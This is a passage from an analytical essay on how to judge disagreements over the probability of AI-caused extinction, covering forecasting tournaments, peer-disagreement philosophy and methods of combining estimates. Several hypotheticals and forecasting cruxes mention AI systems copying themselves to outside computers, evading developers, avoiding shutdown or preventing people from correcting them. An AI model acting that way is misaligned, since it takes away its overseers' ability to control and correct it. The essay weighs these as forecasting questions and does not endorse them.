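The lower factor is closer to the truth, although a result on reading comprehension adds something to a result on mathematics. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten interpret the period from 2022 to 2026 as one correlated failure. A good forecaster's 95% predictions should fail 5% of the time, and if progress on all AI tests moves together, many can fail at once. On that interpretation, we shouldn't expect forecasters to keep erring in the same direction. Others suspect that the method that usually works best, starting from how often something has happened and adjusting slightly,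 fails for AI. People who reasoned from one big idea, such as the steady gains from using more computing power, have done better. That would be worse for the superforecasters, because their usual method would fail on the subject where we most want their help.

The experts don't deserve much credit either. They gave each of the four outcomes less than an even chance. If the outcomes were independent, someone who had said 50% for each would have given the full set a probability about 31 times higher than the experts did. In earlier contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised on MATH and MMLU, experts were not always the better group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in the 2023 contest skilled forecasters again predicted too little progress, and experts predicted even less.

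### From faster AI to extinction

The missed forecasts were about how fast AI improves. A p(doom) is roughly the chance of very powerful AI multiplied by the chance of extinction if such AI is built, and no test score measures the second factor.

How much the surprise should raise a low estimate depends on which factor made it low. The sceptics in Karger's later project already gave very powerful AI a 90% chance, so becoming certain of it would raise their 0.1% estimate for extinction only to 0.11%. Another sceptic might reach 0.4% by giving powerful AI a 10% chance and extinction a 4% chance if it comes. If the benchmark results persuade him to triple the 10% and he keeps the 4%, his estimate must triple to 1.2%. Before using the Olympiad against a low p(doom), a critic should ask whether the person was counting on slow progress.

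The speed of AI progress may also affect the other factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey, conducted between May and June 2026, in which its expert panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people across cognitive and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt.

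These figures let us estimate how much the surprise should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that she gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. Her risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the four results make rapid progress three times as likely relative to slow, its chance rises to 43% and her risk to 5.4%. Even if she used the inflated factor of 65, her risk would reach only 9.5%. It can't exceed 10%, because that is the experts' figure for the risk if progress is rapid. By contrast, the estimates of the worried and sceptical groups in Karger's project differed by a factor of 250.

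### What a good record licenses

The XPT data give little support to the argument that superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is probably right because they are proven forecasters. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had clustered around a low or high figure for extinction, we would have some reason to prefer that figure, but they didn't.

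Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Nobody knows yet how accurate the long-run estimates are, so the study could only compare short-run accuracy with what people believe about 2100. It also used 38 questions to measure each person's accuracy, which gives an imprecise measure that would hide a weak relationship if one existed.

Another reason for caution about applying the superforecasters' record to extinction is that it comes from tournaments with clear-cut questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that real problems are messier, and that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers who were already interested in forecasting. They are very good at what the tournaments test. When researchers combined many people's forecasts, superforecasters achieved a Brier score of 0.146 and regular forecasters 0.195, where lower is better. But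 someone who is excellent at predicting whether a government will fall by December may have no special insight into what a superintelligent machine would do.

Evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that people made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead, about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. So specialist knowledge can help with forecasts that far ahead on some subjects, but we can't tell in advance whether AI is one of them.

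*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) examines whether speeding up science is worth the added danger from engineered viruses. The answer can depend heavily on which group's forecasts we trust. The annual extinction risk Clancy inferred from the experts' XPT forecasts was 140 times the one he inferred from the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, faster science could be a mistake if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, that future would have to be worth vastly more.

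Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, but he didn't claim that the tournament's forecasts were correct. He called the forecasts the best that anyone could feasibly produce, and said that people who wanted a different default should explain why. That is a fair way to use the forecasts. However, he wrote in May 2024, before the accuracy results came out. Those results make it harder to use track records as a reason to prefer the superforecasters to the experts.

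A forecasting record is most informative about questions like those that produced it. For example, experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That event is near and fairly well defined, so anyone who calls the forecast absurd should give an argument. On extinction by 2100, a good record shows that a forecaster can handle small probabilities and isn't easily carried away. We should give that some weight, though not enough to call people irrational for disagreeing with her. We also shouldn't fault people for lacking a tournament record, since the XPT's experts, whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of a field, did as well as the superforecasters.

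### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also tried to reward good judgment on questions that nobody could grade. As Clancy describes, they sometimes asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and rewarded the closest predictions. Researchers call accuracy in predicting other people's forecasts "intersubjective accuracy".

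If people are scored on how well they predict other participants' answers, they can learn their scores within months instead of waiting until 2100. When the other participants are well informed and try to be accurate, a person's best guess about their answers will often be her best guess about the world. But the method doesn't penalize a mistake that all the forecasters share. A participant who correctly predicted that superforecasters would give an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance would have earned full marks on that question. Someone who privately thought gold was likely would have had to hide that view to do equally well.

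Scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts can't settle an argument between people who understand each other. Someone with a p(doom) of 40% may know that most superforecasters will say less than 1%, and so score highly. If he guesses that they will say 20%, he doesn't understand the people he disagrees with. The same is true of a sceptic who expects worried experts to say 99%. Before calling the other side irrational, a critic could try to predict what its members think and then ask them.

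### Forecasting smaller disasters

The forecasting project that Harford described is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four eligible AI models that score highest on an index of general capability, with only one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of their four forecasts.

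AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute asked the experts on its panel a similar question.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Less than two weeks later, Harford put the AIRO figure for that year at under 5%, possibly because a later run had produced a different figure.

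AI models are better placed than people to answer hundreds of such questions because they don't get tired. They also have a forecasting record, though it is narrow. The institute says a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on its own test, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Models had done less well on other tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which brings together 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the site's top human forecasters still beat individual AI systems as of May 2026.

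Some of AIRO's forecasts resemble the questions in that record less than others do. The institute asks each model how the risk would change if AI improved faster than the model expects. This seems informative when the inputs look ordinary. When the models assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. But Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested an earlier generation of AI systems on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. Astral Codex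 Ten counts this among their failures.

AIRO's forecasts about smaller harms may be its most useful, because we will find out whether they were right. The project tracks epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against people's intentions, at several levels of severity. One level is either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage.

It is hard to estimate the chance of extinction from the frequency of smaller disasters. Suppose we learned that AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths have a 10% chance of happening each year. An event that killed all eight billion of us would be eight million times as large. If every tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,200 a year. If every tenfold increase divides the probability by ten, it is 1 in 80 million. We could learn little from a few years of data on smaller disasters about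 which pattern holds for much deadlier ones. There may also be no single pattern, since an AI system that takes control from people is not just a larger version of a software error in a power grid.

### Choosing questions that can separate the two sides

The 2026 panel also forecast smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035.

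The superforecasters' 70% shows that they do have some worries about AI. It is also so close to the experts' 62% that neither result would change many minds about which group forecasts better. If the event happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 70 to 62, and if it doesn't, it will favour the experts by 38 to 30. The XPT has a better question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, although if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

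A useful question also needs an outcome that people will agree on. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations carry on as usual. We will soon be able to check some of the thresholds for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. But the definition also covered intangible harms such as the collapse of privacy. In 2030 some people will say that privacy collapsed years ago and others that it never did, so forecasters who disagreed could each claim to have been right.

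*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents 75 questions about near-term events whose outcomes would change someone's estimate of AI risk. The questions came from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

Suppose a woman has a p(doom) of 10%. She gives a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and evade its developers for a month. She says her p(doom) would rise to 30% if that happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. Her estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she said instead that her p(doom) would stay at 10% if it didn't happen, her estimates would be incoherent, because her present p(doom) should then be 14%. A sceptic should answer the same questions. If he says that nothing by 2030 could raise his estimate, he has to explain why.

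By 2030 we will be able to score her 20% estimate, but not the 30% or the 5%, which are her estimates of what the event would mean for extinction. To judge those, we have to examine her reasons.

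## Judging people who still disagree after sharing their evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked well-informed people who disagreed about the chance of extinction to explain their reasons to each other. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they started. This shows that one side was being stubborn only if a reasonable person has to change her mind when someone equally well informed disagrees with her, and philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

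### Two attempts at persuasion

The first attempt was the XPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

The second was the project Karger described, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 worried people and 11 sceptics read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

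The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by less in terms of odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. The odds the worried group gave to catastrophe were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

Researchers in other fields often find it hard to change their opponents' minds too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, but nobody can run a study like that on extinction.

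The participants looked instead for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly found the theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' estimates.

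Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. So participants already treated other people's opinions as evidence, at least when those people were on their side.

### The case for moving toward a peer

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen says each should become about as confident in her friend's answer as in her own. The friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other's answer on the grounds that the share is $43, because that is what they disagree about.

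Adam Elga defended a similar rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Under his rule, you estimate, before hearing someone's answer, how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree. If you think the chances are even, you should still think so after learning that you do disagree.

This rule constrains anyone with an extreme estimate. If a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that 20% is the right figure, his own p(doom) should be at least 1%. If his p(doom) is 0.12%, he can give the 20% figure at most a 0.6% chance of being right. Similarly, someone with a p(doom) of 99% can give the sceptics' figure only about a 1% chance. A person at 20% has more room to give weight to opposing views. She might think the arguments alone justify 40% and have halved that out of respect for the sceptics.

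The sceptic can reply that he would then have to raise his estimate whenever a small group gives a frightening one. He needs to give the worried people a 5% chance of being right only if they are about as reliable as he is.

Christensen also allows an exception for absurd answers. If your friend says that each person's share is larger than the whole bill, you may conclude that she made the mistake. Many people in the AI dispute dismiss the other side's p(doom) as absurd in the same way. But everyone at the table can read the total on the bill, and there is no comparable figure that both sides accept as a limit on p(doom).

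### The case for standing firm

Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that disagreement alone is not a reason to give up a well-supported estimate. Suppose two forecasters read the same reports, which in fact support an estimate of 2%. One reads them carefully and estimates 2%, while the other misunderstands them and estimates 30%. If they split the difference at 16%, the careful forecaster gives up a well-supported estimate because someone else made a mistake. On Kelly's view she should keep it, since the reports still support 2%.

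The problem with this advice is that the careless forecaster will think it applies to him, since he is just as sure that he understood the reports. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly took a position between the two. A peer's opinion is evidence that you may have made a mistake, but the reports still count as evidence. So both forecasters should revise their forecasts, and the careless one should revise his more.

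If Kelly is right, a critic can't identify the irrational party by how little they changed their mind. The sceptics' shift from 0.10% to 0.12% might be a sign of stubbornness or the right response to weak arguments. To find out which, the critic has to assess the arguments about AI.

### When the same evidence permits different answers

The restaurant bill has one correct answer. Some philosophers, known as permissivists, think evidence is often less decisive, so two people can have the same evidence and reasonably hold different credences. For example, they might start from different priors, or one might trust long chains of argument more than the other.

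Roger White objected in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) that if the evidence left two answers open, a person could do as well by taking a pill that made her believe one of them at random. Miriam Schoenfield answered this kind of objection in *Permission to Believe* (2014) by arguing that a person who has thought about the question has standards she trusts to lead her to the truth, and by those standards one of the answers is better.

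*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by Robert Aumann. If two rational people have the same priors, update by the laws of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, then those estimates must be identical. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. If two people meet the other conditions and still disagree, they must have started from different priors. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge.

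Starting points can matter for a very long time. To raise a sceptic's probability of doom from 0.12% to 20%, an event would have to be 208 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. A worried participant who interpreted the event the same way would go from 20% to 98%. Both would have responded correctly, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 208.

A sceptic who appeals to permissivism and says that the evidence permits his estimate of 0.12% needs a further argument before he can call 20% irrational, and the same holds for a worried person who defends 20% this way and wants to call 0.12% irrational. It is also easier to believe that the same evidence permits both 3% and 8% than that it permits both 0.12% and 20%, which differ by a factor of nearly 170.

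### Whether the forecasters are peers

Philosophers usually call two people peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally able and careful. Elga instead counts them as peers if each would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed.

The two groups in the collaboration had much the same evidence, and each could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. But when the worried participants described their own position, their first point was that survival requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. A reader of the institute's results noticed that the sceptics left this point out when they described the worried position. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31, although the worried participants were all specialists and presumably knew many of the arguments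 already.

Their ability is harder to compare. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but in the XPT superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions. The institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. We can't tell from such impressions of 22 people who is more likely to be right about 2100.

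Elga recognised that people in real controversies rarely disagree about only one thing. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each has reasons to think the other unreliable on the whole subject. The AI groups also disagreed about related questions. They cited different precedents, and the sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group was more willing to rely on them. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If each group had to ignore all these disagreements when judging the other's reliability, it would have very little basis for the judgment.

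A critic can still check whether people apply their own principles consistently. One reader of the results asked whether the worried group trusts many-step arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. The sceptics' appeal to the slow pace of past change needs a similar check. They put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, yet expected people to remain in charge for another 350 years. They may have good reasons, such as the importance of physical abilities, but the institute lists the explanation for this gap as an open question.

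Another reader thought the sceptics' failure to change their minds was a strong sign that the case for worry is inadequate. He argued that superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake, whereas worried people may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and so have more reason to cling to their view. That difference in motive is plausible, but the institute recruited these sceptics because they disagreed strongly with the worried, so we should expect them to be hard to persuade. The worried specialists also heard the sceptics' best case, and most of the disagreement remained.

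### Whether sceptics know the subject

Two people aren't peers on a subject if one of them doesn't know it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with the concepts of AI safety were the least concerned. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

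The link between familiarity and concern was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also attended. They know terms like this from their work and were far more worried than the others, so they may have produced much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

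We also can't tell from a single survey whether learning the concepts makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn the concepts. Nor does knowing the concepts better show that worried people are right, just as a priest's knowledge of theology doesn't settle whether God exists. Field ran a small test of how experts respond to the arguments, giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. That is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the case, though reading for under five minutes is a weak test.

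Anyone who uses the survey to call sceptics ignorant should also mention that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. When they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% of pairs about AI's effect on jobs and 26% of pairs about its effect on human relationships.

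The arguments over existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causal beliefs. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has given a p(doom) of 99%, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and he says countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

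So neither man's view rests on denying a known fact. If the podcast is a good guide, new evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, which it couldn't do if they disagreed about whether extinction would be bad. But we should be careful about relying on the podcast, because for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection, the AI models had to fill in at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

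Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. This fits the worried group's greater trust in long arguments, but a reader of the institute's results suggested a simpler explanation, that someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

### Why each side hears mostly agreement

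Agreement within a group is weak evidence if it is what brought the group together, though people often feel more confident when everyone they know agrees with them. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were strongly biased towards concern. He was too, having chosen to work on existential risk. He expected this to affect his thinking for reasons unrelated to the truth, and said he had tried to allow for it in his numbers, though only "hazily".

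Suppose 1,000 researchers study the arguments and 100 of them become worried. Of the worried, 80 take jobs in AI safety, as do 18 of the other 900. Then 80 of the 98 researchers in AI safety are worried (82%), compared with 20 of the 902 elsewhere (about 2%). A worried safety researcher and an unworried researcher in another field could both honestly report that most of their colleagues who have studied the question agree with them. We can therefore learn very little about who is right from how many people in either group are worried. The worried may still be right, because people who correctly see a danger also tend to work on it.

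The adversarial collaboration's figures have the same limitation. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruist community referred the worried participants. The 20% is the median of 11 people chosen because they were worried, and the 0.12% is the median of 11 chosen because they weren't.

Audiences are also self-selected. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of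 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

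Newcomers can reasonably change their minds when they first hear an argument, but which way they move may depend on whose lecture they attend. These newcomers heard one advocate, in a room full of people who mostly agreed with him. People who already know an argument can reasonably keep their views when they hear it again, which may be part of why participants in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration moved so little.

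### Combining 0.12% and 20%

A minister who can't tell which group is right may want to combine their estimates. The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.0173.

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of about 1.7%. If a long pause in AI development breaks even at a 2% risk, as in the earlier example, it is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1.7%, so the minister's choice of average would decide the policy.

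Neither average is neutral between the two groups. If the true figure is 10%, the sceptics' odds are too low by a factor of 93 and the worried group's are too high by a factor of 2.2. If it is 1.7%, both groups' odds are off by a factor of about 14. In percentage points, however, both groups are off by about 10 if the true figure is 10%, while at 1.7% the sceptics are off by 1.6 and the worried group by 18.

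The plain average suits someone who thinks one group has the right picture of AI but can't tell which. She gives each group a 50% chance of being right, so she would still get 10% even if the sceptics had said 0.0001%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are looking at the same evidence and making errors of similar size in opposite directions. It gives very low estimates more influence. If the sceptics had said 0.0001%, it would be 0.05%, and a single estimate of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other estimates were.

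Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that a method built on averaging the logarithms of the odds did better than plain averages on geopolitical questions. The geometric mean works in the same way, so this finding gives it some support. But those forecasters were answering short-run questions and were not split into two camps with such different pictures of the world.

The minister could also give one group more weight than the other.

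| Weight given to each group | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 1.7% |
| Three times as much to the sceptics | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| Three times as much to the worried | 15% | 6.2% |

She would have to give the sceptics 92% of the weight to get 1.7% from a plain average, and the worried group 85% to get 10% from the geometric mean. Anyone who publishes a combined figure should therefore state the method and the weights, so that readers who trust the two groups differently can recalculate it.

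## Judging the dismissal of doomsday claims as a class

Many people ignore the latest prediction of the end of the world without weighing 0.12% against 20%, because many earlier predictions were wrong. The blogger algon33 writes in *the doomers were right* that he sometimes hears this argument against existential risks, and cites a comparison by Yann LeCun to show that serious people use it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists the disasters that people now living grew up expecting, including nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources and global warming, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

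Palladium also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the trend. Anyone who follows the rule "predictions of doom have always failed, so ignore this one" skips that evaluation. People need shortcuts, so skipping it can be sensible, but only if the shortcut is ecologically rational, meaning that it suits the environment in which they use it.

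### What the rule has going for it

Dismissing all doomsday claims takes no time or expertise, and it is usually right. Someone who had dismissed every sect, pamphlet and bestseller that predicted the end of civilisation would have been right almost every time.

It also protects people from clever arguments they can't assess. Suppose that one in 1,000 arguments for an approaching doom is correct. A woman who studies such arguments is persuaded by 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. If an argument persuades her, the chance that it is correct is

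(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99 times in 100, she has fallen for a bad argument. If she can't improve her judgement, she may do better by not listening. The same formula gives 8% for a specialist who falls for only 1% of the bad arguments, so the specialist gains more from studying the arguments.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the arguments about AI are the kind that fool clever people. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complains that worried people start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until their reasoning is no longer grounded in experience. Tyler Cowen, who posted the passage, said his own view was not far from Pinker's.

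Pinker also thinks that false alarms do harm. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff reports that Pinker blames them for helping to cause the nuclear arms race and the Iraq war. Pinker also argues that people have limited attention and anxiety, and that constant talk of doom makes them fatalistic. Freitas-Groff replies that Pinker himself considers nuclear weapons a serious problem and presumably wouldn't want people to stop discussing them. That reply is fair for the arms race, but the Iraq war is a better example for Pinker, since governments went to war over weapons that turned out not to exist. Still, the mistake there was to act drastically on poor evidence, and a government could have avoided it without ignoring the warning.

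### When a simple rule works

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have spent decades showing that simple rules can match or beat complicated calculations. Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* describes people who predicted tennis matches by choosing the player whose name they recognised. When based on the collective recognition of amateurs, this rule correctly predicted 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the experts' ratings. It works because people talk about players who win. Few people use it to guess which of two cities is larger if one is Chernobyl, because they know its fame has nothing to do with its size.

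Someone who dismisses doomsday claims could cite this research in support. *Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) argues that probability theory is the best tool when people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, and that simple rules are better when they don't. Nobody knows the probabilities for AI. But a simple rule still has to suit the problem, and there are three reasons to doubt that dismissing doomsday claims as a class does.

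The new case has to resemble the old ones in whatever made the rule succeed. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer call a learning environment "kind" if the situation where people learn closely matches the one where they apply what they learned, and "wicked" if it doesn't. The person using the rule also needs to find out when it has failed. Finally, the failures have to be tolerable, since a rule that is right 999 times in 1,000 may be a bad one if the remaining case kills everyone.

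The rule also doesn't distinguish one warning from another. Todd and Gigerenzer measure a cue partly by how often it distinguishes between the options, whether or not it picks the right one. Every doomsday warning predicts doom, so a person who relies on this fact alone can't pick out the warning that matters.

### Whether the old doomsdays resemble this one

Forecasts of famine and scarcity are the best examples in favor of dismissing doomsday claims as a class. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed millions, far fewer than he predicted, and food production outpaced population growth. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in 1990 after inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid him $576.

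Simon had a reason to expect to win his bet. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less or invent a substitute. Forecasts of scarcity therefore tend to fail for the same reason each time, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a new one. The equivalent for AI would be that people notice each failure and fix it before a worse one happens. If they will, the failed forecasts are good evidence against AI doom, but they are much weaker evidence if a sufficiently capable system could prevent people from correcting it. So a person who uses the famine forecasts against a high p(doom) needs to argue that mistakes with AI will be correctable, and is then making an argument about AI rather than dismissing the claim as one of a class.

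Other items on the usual list are not clear failures. Palladium traces the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when writers everywhere expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Some of them foresaw the bombing of cities. Civilisation survived the next war, which killed tens of millions of people. People prevented other predicted catastrophes by acting on the warnings. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so counting the absence of a catastrophe as a failed prediction wrongly credits the people who dismissed the warning.

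In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes the habit of listing a few mistaken fears. His main example is a series of posts about past panics over coffee. One mistaken fear shows only that such fears exist, which everybody already knew. Someone could equally list dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To argue from a list of mistaken fears, a person would have to show that people worry needlessly more often than they fail to worry when they should, and Alexander suspects that nobody has shown this. He adds in a footnote that kings and queens feared people would plan revolutions in coffee houses, and that people did plan them there.

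Alexander admits that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story doesn't make superintelligence any more likely, just as the coffee story doesn't make it any safer. The argument that experts are wrong now because they have wrongly dismissed things before has the same fault as the rule it opposes.

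### A record that only survivors can read

People who use the rule get no useful feedback about extinction, because nobody would be left to add a correct forecast to the record.

City AM's *Risk savvy* retells Gigerenzer's story of a turkey that understands probability. A farmer feeds it every day, and after 100 days it is almost certain that his arrival means food. Then it is killed for Christmas. The turkey's arithmetic was sound. Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of a first failure after n days of being fed, so the turkey would have been 99% confident of being fed on the day it died. Its mistake was to assume that every day would be like the ones before, and it had no way to learn what had happened to earlier turkeys.

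Suppose people on each of 1,000 planets face 100 predicted dooms, each with a 5% chance of killing everyone. About six planets survive all 100. Historians there find 100 failed predictions and conclude that doom-mongers are always wrong, though their ancestors were very lucky. If each predicted doom instead had a 0.1% chance of coming true, about 905 planets would survive, and their historians would find the same record of 100 failed predictions.

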